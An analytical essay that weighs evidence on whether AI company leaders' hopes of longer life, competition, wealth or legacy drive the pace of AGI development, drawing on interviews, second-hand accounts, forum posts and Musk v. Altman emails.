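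Altman may have changed his mind since 2018, or he may have learned that talk of immortality embarrasses a chief executive. His denial came after Swisher raised the "trope" of Silicon Valley men who want to live forever, in an interview for a CNN series on longevity that Medicine Hat News' *Kara Swisher examines the science, tech and business of living longer* (2026) describes. A denial prompted in that setting is weaker evidence than an unprompted one. Still, it would be wrong to quote the 2018 remark as his present view without the later ones.

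Grief does not fit well as the motive for Altman's interest in longevity. Gizmodo traces that interest to about 2015, when he came across experiments that rejuvenated old mice with young blood. His father died of a heart attack later, in 2018, and Altman has said the loss affected him deeply. When he explained Retro to Swisher, he talked about ageing as the common cause of many diseases and about promising laboratory results.

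Altman gives other reasons when he discusses pace. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A year earlier he said in a television interview that becoming a father had "totally rewired all of my priorities", and that colleagues were glad because they thought it would help him make better decisions for humanity (Smith, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*, 2025). Bostrom observed that concern for a child is a reason to launch later. Showing that Altman acted on this concern would require an example of a release he delayed because of it.

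### What Altman's biographers add

Two books published in 2025 describe Altman at length. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote one of them, *The Optimist*, with his cooperation. W. W. Norton's page for the book quotes a review by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who says it shows Altman using Elon Musk's fears about AI to raise enormous sums while slowly making OpenAI his own. The review is evidence about money and control, but Hagey also gives Altman a moral motive. In an audio interview, *Keach Hagey explores Sam Altman's upbringing in St. Louis, Missouri*, she describes a school that taught pupils they had a responsibility to improve the world.

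Karen Hao, the technology reporter who wrote *Empire of AI*, was one of the few journalists to gain inside access to OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. However, Altman wrote in 2025 that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two books, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, Hao says that "quasi-religious movements" have developed around AI in Silicon Valley. This doesn't necessarily support the critics, because a belief in AGI can resemble a religion without promising believers a longer life.

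Hao's book also contains much of the competition explanation. In *Empire of AI*, a blog post about the book, Wink picks out "the need to be first or to perish" as the idea that started the race. Altman argued that if OpenAI didn't pursue superintelligence, Google or China would. That argument can persuade people who don't fear death, and it was useful for raising money.

The two authors' sources could mislead them in different ways. A biographer who needs Altman's cooperation may accept his account of his motives, while one who relies on his former colleagues may hear mostly from people who lost an argument with him. Where both kinds of book point to ambition and control as his motives, that agreement deserves more weight than either author's guess about what he privately feels.

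### Greg Brockman

Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president. His views became more relevant to release decisions in 2026, when he took over most of the responsibilities of Fidji Simo, OpenAI's former chief executive of AGI deployment. Fortune (2026) reported the change in an interview with Simo.

In November 2026 Brockman told a Wall Street Journal conference that he expected AI to make major progress against disease within 12 to 18 months. He then spoke of "death becoming a choice" and said, "All of this is possible" (quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026). He had just brought up the suffering that everyone shares, so the remark fits a general wish to cure disease at least as well as a wish to save himself. He gave no date for death becoming optional, and he did not say in that passage that OpenAI should accept more danger to get there sooner.

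Brockman has also given a more personal reason. In a January 2024 post, he wrote that his wife had various health problems for more than five years before doctors diagnosed hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects many parts of the body. She had seen one specialist after another, each concerned with a single area. *Greg Brockman's Personal Motivation for AGI in Healthcare*, a web page about the post, summarises his conclusion that medicine needs tools with both depth and breadth, and that AGI could be one of them if people develop it responsibly.

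This comes close to the bereavement motive. It also explains why a narrow medical program might not satisfy him, since the trouble he describes came from specialists each treating only part of the body. But his condition that people develop AGI responsibly allows for caution, and his argument doesn't depend on OpenAI being first.

Simo responded to illness differently. She has spoken publicly about having POTS, a disorder in which the heart races when a person stands up, and she co-founded ChronicleBio to work on chronic diseases like it. She told Fortune that her main focus since leaving was her own recovery. So a senior executive with a direct interest in medical progress could pursue it through a specialised company as well as through AGI. Her case also shows why an executive's illness can't by itself explain a company's schedule.

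### Dario Amodei

Amodei connects a death with the speed of research more directly than any other leader of a frontier developer. His father died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness that killed half its patients. Within four years, a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure it 95% of the time. The newsletter Big Technology reported this in a July 2025 profile that drew on interviews with Amodei and many people who know him.

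Amodei was studying theoretical physics at Princeton but switched to biology after his father died of an illness. He studied the retina and later, at Stanford, the proteins in and around tumours. That work persuaded him that biology's problems were "beyond human scale" and needed hundreds or thousands of researchers. AI seemed to him the only technology that could fill the gap.

He now uses his father's death to answer people who call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down. "My father died because of cures that could have happened a few years [earlier]," he told the newsletter, adding that he understood the technology's benefits. Fortune (2025) reported that the death taught him "the urgency of solving the relevant problems". He explicitly links this motive, which comes from bereavement, to the pace of AI development.

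Amodei still supports some restrictions. In the same year, he argued against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation and in favour of controls on chip exports to China. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, accused him of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie. Someone who wants to spare other families the same loss has reason both to speed up cures and to prevent a disaster that would kill those families. Which reason is stronger depends on how dangerous the person thinks AI is.

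Amodei said as much in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought that if people lived to 150, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they wanted, though he warned that biology might not allow it. He said he focused on AI's risks because they were the only obstacle to this future. The healthy 40-year-old in the one-year version of Bostrom's calculation would agree with him. Amodei was 41 at the time, but he presented longer life as a benefit to people in general, not as a personal hope.

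His account is more credible because he changed fields long before he had a company to promote. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, told Big Technology that his father's death shaped the course of his life. She knew him before Anthropic existed, so he probably didn't invent the connection for its investors. There is good evidence that his father's death drew him into biology and then AI, but the profile gives no case of it changing a model's release date.

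### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis talks about curing disease more than about escaping death. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade or so. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. His 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

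These statements express a general wish to cure disease. Hassabis also pursues it directly through Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company he founded to discover drugs with AI. In January 2025, Greenfield reported the company's announcement that it would have an AI-designed drug in trials by the end of that year. Someone who wants cures and has a specialised company working on them has less reason to rush to release a general chatbot, and Hassabis has said he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer.

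He says just as often that he is motivated by a wish to understand the nature of reality. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography that draws on long interviews with Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby also gives his scientific curiosity a central place. Curiosity isn't one of the four motives, but it too can make a person impatient, because they have to be alive to learn the answer. As with Hagey's book, many hours with a willing subject give the biographer a lot of detail about how that person sees himself, but few ways to test it.

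### Larry Page and Sergey Brin

In 2013, long before the present AI race, Page set up Calico, a Google company that studies why people age. Max (2026), in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, describes Calico as the start of a wave of companies with wealthy backers. Also in 2013, Page told Time magazine that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, so it might be a smaller advance than people thought. Like Altman's later argument for Retro, this was about everyone's health, so it shows that Page was interested in longer life but not necessarily in extending his own.

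In 2008 Brin wrote on his blog that he carried a genetic mutation that made him much more likely than average to develop Parkinson's disease, which his mother had. He has since given more than $1 billion to research on the disease. The gifts could reflect a wish to live longer, a wish to spare others his mother's illness, or both. Because the research can go ahead without AGI, it could also give him a reason to be patient about AGI.

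Brin's best-known appeal for speed was instead about beating competitors. In a February 2025 memo to Google's AI staff, which The New York Times reported, he recommended working about 60 hours a week and wrote that the final race to AGI had begun. He and Page hold most of Alphabet's votes, so they could turn a private hope into company policy, but neither the ageing research nor the Parkinson's gifts shows that they have.

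### Elon Musk

In March 2022, Musk repeated his 2021 argument against very long lives and told Döpfner that he would like to stay healthy for longer but wasn't afraid of dying. Three years later, Altman made much the same argument to Döpfner, saying that progress needed new people.

In 2026 Musk sounded more hopeful about the science. TechSpot reports him as saying that longevity or "semi-immortality" is an extremely solvable problem. He reasoned that the whole body ages in step, since nobody has an old left arm and a young right one, so some common program must control ageing and people might be able to change it. But at Davos in January 2026 he repeated that very long lives could leave society rigid, so his optimism about the science doesn't show that he wants a much longer life himself.

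Musk made another remark, more relevant to risk, when he launched the model Grok 4 in July 2025. He said he had worried about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. He thought it would most likely be good, but had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't. In that case, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

That is a wish to witness an event, and it doesn't require AI to lengthen anyone's life. Like the survival motive, it gives Musk a reason to want AI to arrive before he dies. But it applies even if the outcome is terrible, whereas a person who wants to survive has every reason to prevent a catastrophe. Of the statements here, this one comes closest to a leader using a personal wish to reconcile himself to danger. Musk also controls xAI, so no board could stop him from acting on the wish.

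Even so, the remark describes how he feels about AI that he expects to arrive anyway. He didn't say that he had released Grok 4 early, or spent less on making it safe, in order to see the result. People often console themselves about things they believe they can't stop, so he could have said this whether he was hurrying to see the future or had given up trying to prevent it.

### Whether the cures would come in time

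Altman, Page and others are paying for a kind of research that might lengthen their lives without superintelligence. Max reports that in April 2026 doctors gave the first patient an injection meant to return cells in the eye to a younger state. The trial will eventually include 12 people with glaucoma. Its first phase tests only whether the treatment does harm, and could last five years. David Sinclair, the Harvard biologist who helped develop the treatment, hopes that medicines reversing some aspects of ageing will be widely available within 20 years.

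Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, the founding scientist of the ageing company Altos Labs, is less optimistic. Max asked him whether scientists would be able to reverse any of the main signs of ageing during his lifetime. Izpisua Belmonte, who is 66, guessed that it might take 30 years and didn't expect to see it.

In thirty years Altman will be 71, Amodei 73, Hassabis 80 and Musk 85. Kurzweil would be 108. If Belmonte is right, most of the people who run frontier developers have a fair chance of living to see the first such treatments even if AGI comes late, but Kurzweil almost certainly does not. The younger leaders would therefore gain less personally from hurrying. These dates are guesses, and reversing one sign of ageing is far from ending death. A leader who thinks that ordinary research will fail, or who wants to live for centuries more, could still believe that their hopes of a longer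 life depend entirely on AI.

### Cures as advertising

Leaders also talk about cures because people like to hear about them. Altman attended the groundbreaking of a data centre in Michigan in June 2026 and described it as a place where "cancer gets cured", according to a profile published with Swisher's interview. Companies need land, electricity and local consent for such sites, and curing cancer is a more persuasive reason to give residents than making a chatbot faster. TechSpot, writing about Brockman's remarks, similarly suggests that such promises might distract people who complain about data centres.

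Hao told Drilled that because scientists don't agree on what human intelligence is, executives, and Altman in particular, can describe AGI in whatever way helps them overcome the obstacle they face. Investors are one audience for these descriptions. Fortune put the value of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 at $81 billion, and buyers of those shares were partly betting on what AI could do for industries such as medicine.

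In his 2024 essay, Amodei explained that he had mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits, partly because a company leader who does so can sound like a propagandist. When Swisher asked whether OpenAI's health goals were just marketing, Altman said that health was probably among the three most common uses of ChatGPT, but granted that it was only one of the company's goals and that "we're not a health company". His answer shows that health matters to the business, but not how much it matters to him.

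An expensive act that nobody knows about is better evidence of a sincere hope than a speech. Altman's investment in Retro is strong evidence by this standard. He invested in 2021, and the company kept his name secret until 2023 because it feared he would be a distraction, according to Gizmodo, so he could have gained very little public goodwill from it in those two years. Amodei moved into biology before he had anything to sell. Brockman's promise that AI will soon overcome disease is weaker evidence because it required nothing of him, although his post about his wife gives a reason to think he means it.

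Talk of cures can also be both sincere and advertising. A founder who hopes for a cure will mention it to investors, and the money he raises will make him more certain that he is right. Evidence that such talk is good for business therefore doesn't prove that he has no hope of living longer, but it does mean that repeating the claim in public does little to show that he has that hope.

### Being remembered, and leaving a successor

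Leaders speak less openly about wanting to be remembered than about wanting to cure people. In September 2026, Brockman came fairly close to saying he wanted to be remembered. Asked about his childhood in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), he recalled looking for a field in which he could be the best in the world. At school he had considered acting, but he chose science because he thought he could make more of a difference there. Such ambition often goes with a wish for credit, though he was describing himself as a teenager and didn't mention being remembered.

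Grander descriptions of Altman come from other people. The Kirkus review of *The Optimist* quotes Peter Thiel, who funded some of Altman's early work, as telling Hagey that people should treat Altman as "more of a messiah figure". This is an admirer's view and doesn't establish how Altman sees himself. Amodei has said such talk puts him off, and his 2024 essay criticises AI company leaders who speak as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly, like a prophet leading people to salvation.

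A leader can also hope to live on through AI, as parents may through their children. In a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, Altman wrote that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He thought people could either merge with machines or become a side branch of evolution. Eight years later he told Swisher that he thought of AI as a tool. Even if OpenAI's next chief executive were an AI, he said, a person would have to give it a goal, and he liked the idea of writing that instruction himself. The AI would then carry out his wishes after he had left the job, which is closer to a legacy than to a successor with its own aims.

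Amodei has also used the language of parents and children. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a "constitution" that describes the character it wants Claude to have. In a passage that Fortune reprints, Amodei wrote that the document has the feel of "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". The comparison makes AI the child and its developers the parents who will be gone. But Amodei was explaining the tone of a document meant to make a model safe, and a parent who cares how a child turns out has a reason not to rush its upbringing.

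Page's reported view goes further. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Someone with that view might be less afraid of machines replacing people. Musk has since cited the argument as a reason he helped found OpenAI. He was Google's rival by then, and Tegmark's institute had received a large donation from him, so both men had reasons to remember the argument in Musk's favour. Their recollections are also weak evidence of how Page votes his shares.

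If the story is accurate, the two men's disagreement about AI's place after humanity did affect a major decision, because it helped create a new competitor. Musk was motivated by fear that Google would control a dangerous technology, and neither man's hope of living longer was a factor. Someone who worries about safety can therefore still speed up the race by wanting to be the one who shapes AI.

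AI leaders' most candid thoughts about being remembered might be in private letters and diaries. Altman used to write letters to his son about the challenges of his work. Fortune (2026) reported that he stopped when he realised that opponents in a lawsuit could demand them as evidence.

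## Second-hand accounts and what staff say

A leader may say things in private conversation that they would be wary of putting in a letter. A few such remarks are public because someone who heard them, or heard about them, repeated them. The best-known accounts come from Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology. Harris campaigns against the race to AGI and wants the leading powers to agree on limits.

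### A 20% chance of everyone dying

In November 2025, Harris told the podcast host Steven Bartlett that someone had asked a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies about a gamble with a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. By Harris's account, the man answered, "Well, I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia" (The Diary Of CEO, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!*, 2025).

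Harris didn't name the co-founder or his company, or say when the conversation took place. He also left it unclear whether he had been there, because he began by saying that he and Bartlett both knew people who'd had private conversations, but then described this one as something he had "heard from" the co-founder.

Bartlett replied that he had heard the same thing, nearly word for word, from a friend who had spoken to "the founder of maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both men were struck by how casually the founder had said it. Without names or dates, it is unclear whether the stories concern two founders or one conversation that reached both men through the same circle of friends, so the second story adds little support to the first.

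| Remark | Original speaker | Who passed it on | People between speaker and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take a 20% risk for utopia | An unnamed co-founder | Harris, possibly after hearing it from someone else | One or more |
| Nearly the same remark | An unnamed founder | Bartlett's friend, then Bartlett | Two |
| Leaders feel they will "die either way" | Several unnamed leaders, summarised together | Harris's friend, then Harris | Two |
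| Some expect to live forever if AI goes well | "Some of them" | Harris, who gave no source | At least one |
| The risk is well above 5%, but they are caught in a race | Unnamed company heads | Bartlett's friend, then Bartlett | Two |

Even if Harris reports the co-founder's words exactly, we can't tell from them whether he was hoping for a longer life or greater wealth. He was talking about utopia, which could mean longer life, enormous wealth or an end to drudgery. By Bostrom's and Jones's calculations, a 20% risk can be worth taking for a modestly longer life, or for faster economic growth alone if someone still gets a lot out of becoming richer.

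The gamble also leaves out the option of waiting. By the earlier one-year rule, a healthy, middle-aged founder who mainly wanted to stay alive would usually have good reason to ask for more time. "Accelerate" makes more sense if he thought safety work was nearly useless, or expected a rival to go ahead anyway. Or he may have been answering a question that offered no third choice.

### "They'll die either way"

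Harris also repeated a friend's summary of interviews with many of the top people at AI companies. When the friend pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on the beliefs that events are determined, that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and that this would be good anyway. The friend thought their underlying motive was an emotional wish to meet a being more intelligent than any they had encountered. According to the friend, they felt "they'll die either way" and so would "prefer to light it and see what happens".

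Dying either way could mean that they expect old age to kill them if AI doesn't, which would give them a reason to gamble on a cure. It could also mean that they expect somebody else's AI to kill them if their own doesn't. That would fit the talk of determinism, and it would be a fatalistic version of the competition explanation. Neither reading includes an expectation of being saved, and wanting to see what happens is closer to curiosity than to a survival motive.

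Harris himself added that some leaders think that if they get AI right they "could actually live forever", because a system that had mastered biology could reverse ageing and cure every disease. A leader who had both this hope and the fatalism Harris's friend reported would be like Bostrom's surgery patient. But the two remarks came from different people, and they don't show that any one leader holds both. Bartlett called the friend's summary a perfect description of the private conversations, though he had said earlier that such accounts usually reached him "one step removed".

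Longer life wasn't Harris's main explanation either. When Bartlett asked what motivated the chief executives, Harris started with the chance to own the world economy and the fear of losing to someone worse. That fear, he said, pushes everyone to take shortcuts and care least about safety. Bartlett's own second-hand evidence also points to competition. A billionaire friend had told him that even a 5% chance of disaster would be too much. Some of that friend's friends, who run AI companies, put the chance much higher but felt they had to be first.

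Harris then described a legacy motive to explain why the worst outcome might not deter such people. If AI wipes everyone out, the person who built it will still have created humanity's successor, and Harris thinks there is "kind of ego in that". That would not comfort someone who wanted to survive. The description of Sam Harris's podcast episode with Tristan Harris, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, likewise refers to chief executives "indifferent to extinction risk". Someone who hopes to live for centuries is unlikely to be indifferent, since they would lose more from extinction than anyone else.

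Small changes in wording matter in second-hand accounts. Harris said that Musk had given the same 20% figure to the podcaster Joe Rogan, and had "decided" he would prefer to be there if the worst happened. Harris thought Musk was justifying the race. At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said only that he had somewhat reconciled himself to that possibility. He may have put it more strongly to Rogan. Still, Harris's version describes a choice, while the launch remark expresses resignation, and only a choice could explain a risk decision. There is no recording to compare with the account of the unnamed co-founder.

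### Researchers who smoke

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, told Margaret Brennan in an interview that many AI researchers had taken up smoking to show one another how much they believed in AI. He said they were so sure it would cure cancer that smoking meant "my chips are all in". Brennan answered that this made no sense. The interview aired in part on 11 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and Gruber (2026) reprints the passage in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*.

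Sankar named no researcher, company or source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking*, wrote that Sankar cited no evidence and that it was unclear how many researchers smoked for this reason. Gruber guessed that the researchers must work at Anthropic, but he had no evidence for that.

The closest thing to a first-hand statement comes from Avi Schiffmann, the chief executive of Friend, a startup that makes an AI wearable. He said that by the time a smoker got lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune, credits the quote to a September article in Business Insider. *Smoking Becomes Trendy In Silicon Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), published a few hours after the Fortune article, credits it to Fortune. A reader who saw both articles might think Schiffmann had told two reporters, but there was only one interview.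 Friend isn't a frontier developer, and Schiffmann may have been joking.

Reporters found more ordinary reasons for smoking in the technology industry. Citing Business Insider, Maxwell writes that some founders smoke partly to network, because a cigarette break is a relaxed way to talk to an investor. Jake Jolis, a venture capitalist, said founders who smoke can seem less eager to please, which may make them more attractive to investors like him. Some technology workers have also moved to California from parts of Europe and Asia where smoking is still fairly common. Outside the industry, Scientific American's *Why experts are worried cigarette smoking could be making a comeback* describes young celebrities posing with cigarettes, although smoking has declined steadily for about half a century.

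In the same interview, Sankar attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. He called it a "millenarian doomsday cult" and said, again without evidence, that most American AI researchers shared its outlook. He used the smoking claim to present those researchers as deluded and dismiss their warnings.

Even if he is right about the cigarettes, they are a signal to colleagues. People can signal a belief by taking a risk that someone without the belief would be reluctant to take, and the smoker gains a reputation for conviction. Smoking may show that the smoker expects AI to cure cancer, but it doesn't show much desire to live longer, and arguably shows the opposite. It also causes heart disease and strokes, which could kill a person before any cure arrives. Kurzweil's daily pills are much closer to what one would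 expect from someone trying to live until the cures come.

Smoking is also fairly weak evidence that someone expects AGI soon. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so a 25-year-old who starts now is betting on a cure by about the 2050s and can quit at any time. Many people who doubt that AGI is near might make the same bet.

### People who want AI sooner for themselves

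Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, wrote on X in 2025, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI." He added that for some of his older relatives, it might make a big difference whether AI brought explosive economic growth in ten years or in twenty. He was willing to accept "a certain but not unbounded amount of risk" to speed this up.

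A rough calculation shows why he mentioned older relatives. If the death rates from the earlier example, 3% a year at 75 and 0.2% at 40, double every eight years, a 75-year-old has about a 62% chance of living ten more years but only a 20% chance of living twenty. For a 40-year-old, the chances are 97% and 90%. A delay from ten years to twenty therefore lowers the older person's chance of living long enough by 42 percentage points, and the younger person's by only 7. Much of the impatience that looks like a wish to save oneself could be a wish to save one's parents.

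Sevilla says he hopes to live longer, expects AI to make that possible in time for him, and lets this affect how fast he wants AI to advance. He put the chance of AI turning out badly for humans at 15%, and worried less about a violent takeover than about power falling into a few hands. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi reads him as caring about safety but also having a substantial wish to accelerate. His example shows that the survival motive exists near the industry, but it doesn't tie that motive to a risk decision, since Epoch AI doesn't release frontier models and Sevilla wrote that it shouldn't be his place to make such a decision alone.

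In 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do every kind of job. In their launch statement, which Zvi reprints, they promise "vast abundance" and much higher living standards, and say they want these as soon as possible. They also note that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, and call this market "absurdly large", but they don't mention ageing or death.

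That August, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) extended their argument to medicine. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* argues that cures come slowly mainly because the world economy is too small to supply the infrastructure that new medicine needs. If so, a specialised medical system wouldn't be enough, and someone who wanted cures would have a reason to automate the whole economy. This weakens the inference that a leader who builds general AI instead of medical AI can't care much about health. The paper's conclusion also suits the commercial interests of a company that sells general automation.

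Barnett also makes a moral case, finding the argument that faster AI benefits "people who currently exist" much more compelling than the long-term arguments for delay. He thinks acceleration is acceptable if it comes with adequate safety measures. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a similar argument. It treats the danger from AI as a threat to the eight billion people now alive, not to all future generations, and weighs it against the lives AI could save. Anyone who reasons this way is one of the eight billion, so readers can't distinguish their concern for everyone from their concern for themselves unless they also say whether they would want the same speed if the cures were certain to come after their own death.

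When Mechanize's founders started the company, they didn't expect superintelligence until about 2045. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are twenty years away can support faster automation without believing that it risks anyone's life. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence could come much sooner, writes that he could see why they founded the company given their beliefs, which he considers wrong.

### What forum users said about living forever

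In 2023 a LessWrong user wrote that they wanted to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI would arrive at the last moment that could still save them and the people close to them. In several years around that community, the user had never met anyone else who said this. The few times they raised it in person, people reacted with suspicion or hostility.

The replies showed that others did share the wish, but they drew different conclusions from it:

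- One reader agreed as strongly as possible, and didn't care about a glorious future without themselves and their loved ones in it. That reader had supported research on AI safety for years.
- Another agreed and still favoured a pause, being highly confident that AGI built soon would kill everyone.
- A doctor with a 95-year-old grandfather and a mother with liver disease put the risk of catastrophe at about 30%. He was optimistic that medicine could reach longevity escape velocity within 20 years without superhuman AI, so he couldn't fully endorse speeding up.
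- A reader who put the chance of dying before AGI at about 10% for most people in their twenties and thirties thought acceleration made sense only for someone who was both extremely selfish and likely to die first.

These readers' reasoning was much like that in Bostrom's later models, and few of them wanted to hurry. Others rejected the wish itself. One said that the timing of AGI shouldn't depend on anyone's life expectancy, and another thought most people would see the wish as the morality of a cartoon villain. The original writer also noticed that agreeing on a date would be politically awkward. If each person wants AGI just before their own death, old and young people want different dates, and any agreed date would be too late for some old people.

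Most of the participants used pseudonyms, so nobody can tell whether any of them worked at a frontier developer. One said they agreed with the writer, had discussed the view with one person, and had no plans to argue for it openly. In a 2025 discussion of Sevilla's remarks, another forum user said some people had privately admitted to wanting faster AI so that they might live forever, and guessed that most people who felt this way kept it secret.

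Some people evidently do keep their hope of living longer secret. But critics can't treat silence as a sign of concealment, because then a leader who admits the hope and a leader who never mentions it would both count as evidence for it. A Google DeepMind employee who joined the 2025 discussion said that reducing the risk of extinction was "a fairly large part" of his own motivation, and he was confident that many safety researchers at the big laboratories sincerely shared that aim. He thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders, whose incentives are messier. However, he was vouching for colleagues he liked, and safety staff may want different things from the people who schedule releases.

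*Focusing on longevity research*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the hope of living longer could be used to make people more careful. If medicine promised them very long lives without AGI, they would have more to lose. Someone replied that there was "no evidence that anti-aging is psychologically what's driving the AI race". Sevilla's statement shows that it does affect some people's views on pace, so the reply is too sweeping about individuals. But nothing that Harris, Sankar or the forum users have reported contradicts it as a description of what is known about the companies.

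### The missing surveys

A survey could show how common the wish is. Searches found no survey that asked AI company staff about their motives, and none that asked the public how much risk of extinction they would accept for a longer life. Such surveys may exist inside companies or under other descriptions. The 2023 forum post included an anonymous poll, but its respondents had chosen to read and answer a post about trading safety for immortality, so they aren't a representative sample of AI company staff or the public.

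One reader replied to that post by suggesting a survey question: if pressing a button would cure ageing with probability P and otherwise kill everybody, how high would P have to be before you pressed it? The reader expected people's answers to correlate with their views on how fast AI should advance. Another reader pointed out that the best answer depends on when the next chance to press will come, as it does in Bostrom's models of waiting.

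A better survey would offer a safer button in ten years, and ask people to answer once for themselves and once for their parents. Because some staff may be embarrassed to say they want AI soon so that they can live longer, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the staff would see a few ordinary reasons for wanting AI soon, and the other half would see the same list plus "so that I can live longer". Each person would report only how many reasons apply to them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who hold the extra reason, without anyone having to admit to it. Giving the same lists to software engineers outside AI would show whether that reason is more common among the people building AI.

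## Private emails, diaries and court testimony

Letters and notes from the time can sometimes show what people were thinking when they founded a company eleven years ago, which a survey can't. Many of OpenAI's became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over the company's change from a charity into a business, including emails among the founders and Greg Brockman's private notes. The case also produced testimony under oath. Most of the emails and notes date from 2015 to 2018, when the founders were arguing about how to catch up with Google and who should control the result.

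### How the case ended

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he funded so that they could enrich themselves. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, because he had filed too late. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its unanimous finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk then announced an appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*.

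So the trial didn't settle whose account of the founders' motives is true. If the jurors had ruled on the merits, they would have considered whether the co-founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Neither side had to prove that anyone hoped to live longer, so neither had much reason to look for evidence of it.

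### The reasons the founders gave one another

Habryka (2024) collected the released emails and messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and checked each one for accuracy. Field summarised the trial exhibits for The Verge in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, and a later version covers exhibits released up to 1 May 2026. A line from Brockman's notes comes from Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

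| Reason | Example | Writer and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of Google | "good for someone other than Google to do it first" | Altman, May 2015 | Habryka |
| Fear of AI itself | "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" | Musk, November 2015 | Field |
| Benefit to humanity | "maximal positive human impact" | Altman, December 2015 | Habryka |
| Recruitment | "We need to do what it takes to get the top talent" | Musk, February 2016 | Habryka |
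| Fear of China | "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" | Musk, July 2017 | Habryka |
| Fear of one person controlling AI | "avoid an AGI dictatorship" | Sutskever and Brockman, September 2017 | Habryka |
| Wealth | "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" | Brockman, private notes, 2017 | Bloomberg Law |
| Own survival | None found | | |

The competition explanation appears in the earliest email, which Altman sent to Musk before OpenAI had a name or any investors to please. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. He concluded that somebody other than Google should develop it first.

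Musk expressed the fear more strongly. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he told Brockman to offer higher salaries. That December he complained to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because people there felt less urgency. In July 2017 he sent Brockman an article about China's plans for AI, and Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, add a for-profit business in 2018 that also built hardware, and eventually become a government project.

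The founders wanted money mainly to buy computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in July 2017 that breakthroughs had always come from models that took seven to ten days to train, and that progress therefore depended on how much computing researchers could fit into that time. He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. In a later post about the dispute, OpenAI wrote that the founders had realised they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

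Recruitment directly affected a decision about risk. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a rival, warned Musk that publishing AI technology openly was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever partly agreed, writing that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, openness could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He proposed sharing less as AGI got closer, but thought that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." To prove that hopes of living longer shape such decisions, critics would need a similar exchange in which the stated benefit was a longer life.

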